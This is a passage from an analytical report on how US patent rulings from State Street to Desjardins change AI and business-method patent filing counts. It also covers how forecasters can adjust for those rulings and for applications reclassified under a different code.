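| 1998 to mid-2010 | State Street | Little direct effect | Business-method filings up several-fold, along with the internet boom |
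| Mid-2010 to mid-2014 | Bilski, then Mayo | Diagnostics: many more rejections, total filings steady | Some rejections under Bilski |
| Mid-2014 to 2018 | Alice | Bioinformatics: fewer filings, many more rejections | Business-method filings down about 30% |
| 2019 to September 2025 | New examiner guidance | Probably fewer rejections | Fewer rejections |
| Since September 2025 | Desjardins, against a background of Recentive | Too early to measure | Too early to measure |

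Many of the long series on AI and finance patents, including Timmerman's from 2000 to 2020, span several of these changes in patent law, but the fall in insurers' filings since 2020 has occurred within a single legal period.

A forecaster comparing filings from before and after a ruling can make a rough correction. If Alice cut business-method filings by about 30%, then 70 applications in 2015 correspond to about 100 in 2013. The same correction would be too large for fields where filings fell by only 12%. The ACHP Data Library scores individual patents for exposure to Alice and flags those that Bilski, Mayo or Myriad (a 2013 ruling on genes) may affect. An analyst can drop the most exposed patents and check whether the trend remains.

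Comparison groups can also bias the estimate, because applicants can reword an application so that it is classified under a different code. Suppose that after a ruling, applications in a business-method code fall from 100 to 75, while those in a comparison code rise from 100 to 105. The difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 30 applications. If the five extra applications in the comparison code are there because applicants described their credit models as data processing, the true loss is 20. The estimate counts each of those five twice, as a loss in one code and a gain in the other.

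Staying within one period avoids most of these problems but leaves a short series. In December 2026 an analyst can see complete filings from January 2019 to about June 2025. Those six and a half years are enough to spot a rapid rise, but hardly enough to test whether patents improve a forecast of use. Filings from the next few years will be harder to interpret. If AI filings in health care or finance jump in 2027, the cause could be Desjardins, new products or both, and an analyst couldn't tell which from the counts alone.
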